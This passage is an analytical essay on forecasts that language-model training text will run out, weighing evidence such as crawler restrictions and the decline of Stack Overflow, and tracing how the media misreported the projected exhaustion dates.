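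In two other replies, researchers questioned whether developers need more text. Andy Zou, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested that models already have enough basic knowledge and may now improve by reflecting on it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that text is a narrow source of data. By his calculation, a person would need 170,000 years to read the 10 trillion tokens used to train a modern language model, yet a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data through sight. If either is right, progress could continue after text runs out, but neither argument addresses whether it has run out.

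The best evidence of a shortage is that web text has become harder to access. Among the best and most heavily used web sources in three large datasets, the share of tokens that site owners had closed to crawlers rose from under 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024. Stanford HAI connects the declining supply of open text with new licensing deals, such as Amazon's agreement with the *New York Times* in May 2025. Companies have also bought printed books in bulk.

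These restrictions matter more for quality than for quantity. At the growth rate in the 2024 paper, losing a third of the entire stock would bring the exhaustion date forward by five and a half months. The actual effect on the total stock is probably smaller, because the figures cover only the most valuable sites, and developers who copied those sites earlier may still have the text.

People may also be writing less of the text that developers want. 爱范儿's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), a Chinese article about AI eating up the internet, describes the decline of Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. The site once received more than 200,000 new questions a month, but that number fell below 50,000 within two years of ChatGPT's release. The most skilled contributors were especially likely to leave. Stanford HAI cites an estimate by the firm Graphite that AI has written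 more than half of new online articles since January 2025.

This hardly changes the exhaustion date either. If the stock had stopped growing in 2024 instead of growing by 5% a year, it would be 18% smaller in 2028, and datasets would reach its size less than three months sooner. The greater loss is of current knowledge, because a model trained only on old answers can't learn about software that came out last month.

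Companies are still assembling very large collections of text written by people. Microsoft AI says all 30 trillion of its tokens come from public and licensed human-generated data, including web pages and code. Some may be repeats, but the total is nearly three times the high-quality stock that was forecast to run out in 2024.

Developers also don't train as if text were their tightest limit. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters for each token, on about 2,350 tokens per active parameter. Under the rule for dense models, the best use of the same computation would be to train a much larger model on less than 4 trillion tokens. Meta used ten times as much text to get a model that is cheaper to run, whereas a company desperately short of text would have moved toward the larger model.

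A limited budget can also end a training run well before the text runs out. Arcee AI explains in *Trinity Large* that its budget covered just over 30 days on 2,048 NVIDIA chips, and that it designed the model around that limit.

The case for a shortage is stronger for the largest developers, which have far bigger computing budgets and keep their datasets secret. They have published nothing showing that good text has run out. It is much more plausible that they can no longer double their supply of it every eight months, which would be enough to support Sutskever's point.

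Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that synthetic text can fully replace real text in pretraining, though mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster. It also argues that better selection of existing text now matters more than collecting additional text, and gives Olmo 3 as its main example. A 32-billion-parameter version of the model supposedly performs comparably to xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters.

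The comparison supports this claim less well than the wording suggests. Stanford HAI illustrates it with a mathematics competition on which Olmo 3 scored 78.1% and Grok 4 scored 92.7%. These scores also depend heavily on training after pretraining, so neither isolates the effect of choosing better text.

### How the date spread

The forecast quickly reached a wide audience. In November 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that the kinds of text used to train language models might run out as early as 2026. The wording in the paper's abstract was "before 2026", which made 2026 the latest date rather than the earliest.

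A year later, The Conversation's *Researchers warn we could run out of data to train AI* accurately repeated both of the abstract's forecasts but did not explain that the low-quality stock included the high-quality one, so a reader would naturally assume the two were separate.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* reprinted the medians and intervals from the paper's table and said that developers could deplete high-quality text by 2024 and low-quality text within two decades. The report came out in April 2024. Llama 3, released the same week, had a dataset larger than the stock in the table, and the supposed exhaustion had no visible effect.

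Coverage of the new forecast also mentioned 2026, but with a different meaning. O'Brien (2024), in *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out*, an Associated Press story, put the exhaustion of public text at roughly the turn of the decade. The headline gave only the earliest year in the range, "as early as 2026". Readers who remembered the 2022 coverage now had two reasons to associate that year with running out of text, since it had been the latest date for a small stock and was now the earliest date for a much larger one.

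*Nature* used the median year instead, and reported that datasets would match "the total estimated stock of public online text" around 2028. The article also gave a figure of 3,100 trillion tokens for all text on the internet, including private text. The 2028 projection uses a different figure, an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

In its 2025 edition, Stanford HAI replaced the old date with a range of 2026 to 2032 and explained why the authors had revised it. Stanford HAI did not assess whether the old prediction had come true, although the same chapter put Llama's training data at roughly 15 trillion tokens, well past the old mark. The correction would lead readers to conclude that the whole forecast had been too pessimistic, even though its projection of demand had been right.

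In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI keeps Epoch AI's new range for the depletion date, but first writes that leading researchers consider the pool of high-quality human text and web data exhausted. Stanford HAI doesn't say whether the two statements refer to the same stock, so the reader has to guess how text could be exhausted already and also run out by 2032.

### Two forecasts in one sentence

In August 2026, 爱范儿 combined the old and new forecasts in an article on the Chinese portal ifeng. It wrote that training will exhaust public human text between 2026 and 2032, and that high-quality text may run out as early as 2026, two years before public text as a whole.

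The 2024 stock excludes text that is too poor for training, so it should not be treated as the old stock of all text, as it is in the second half of that statement. It replaced the high-quality stock and cannot also replace the larger stock.

The two-year gap appears to come from subtracting 2026, the latest year for the old high-quality stock, from 2028, the median for the new one. Comparing the two medians would give four years, but most of that difference would come from the change in method.

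The prediction of 2026 was also out of date, because training datasets had passed the size of the 2022 high-quality stock more than two years before the article appeared.

The best text could still run out about two years before the rest, as the rough division of the 2024 stock by Nemotron-CC's quality grades suggested. But that calculation uses one method to estimate both dates, and its top grade is a different collection from the high-quality stock of 2022.
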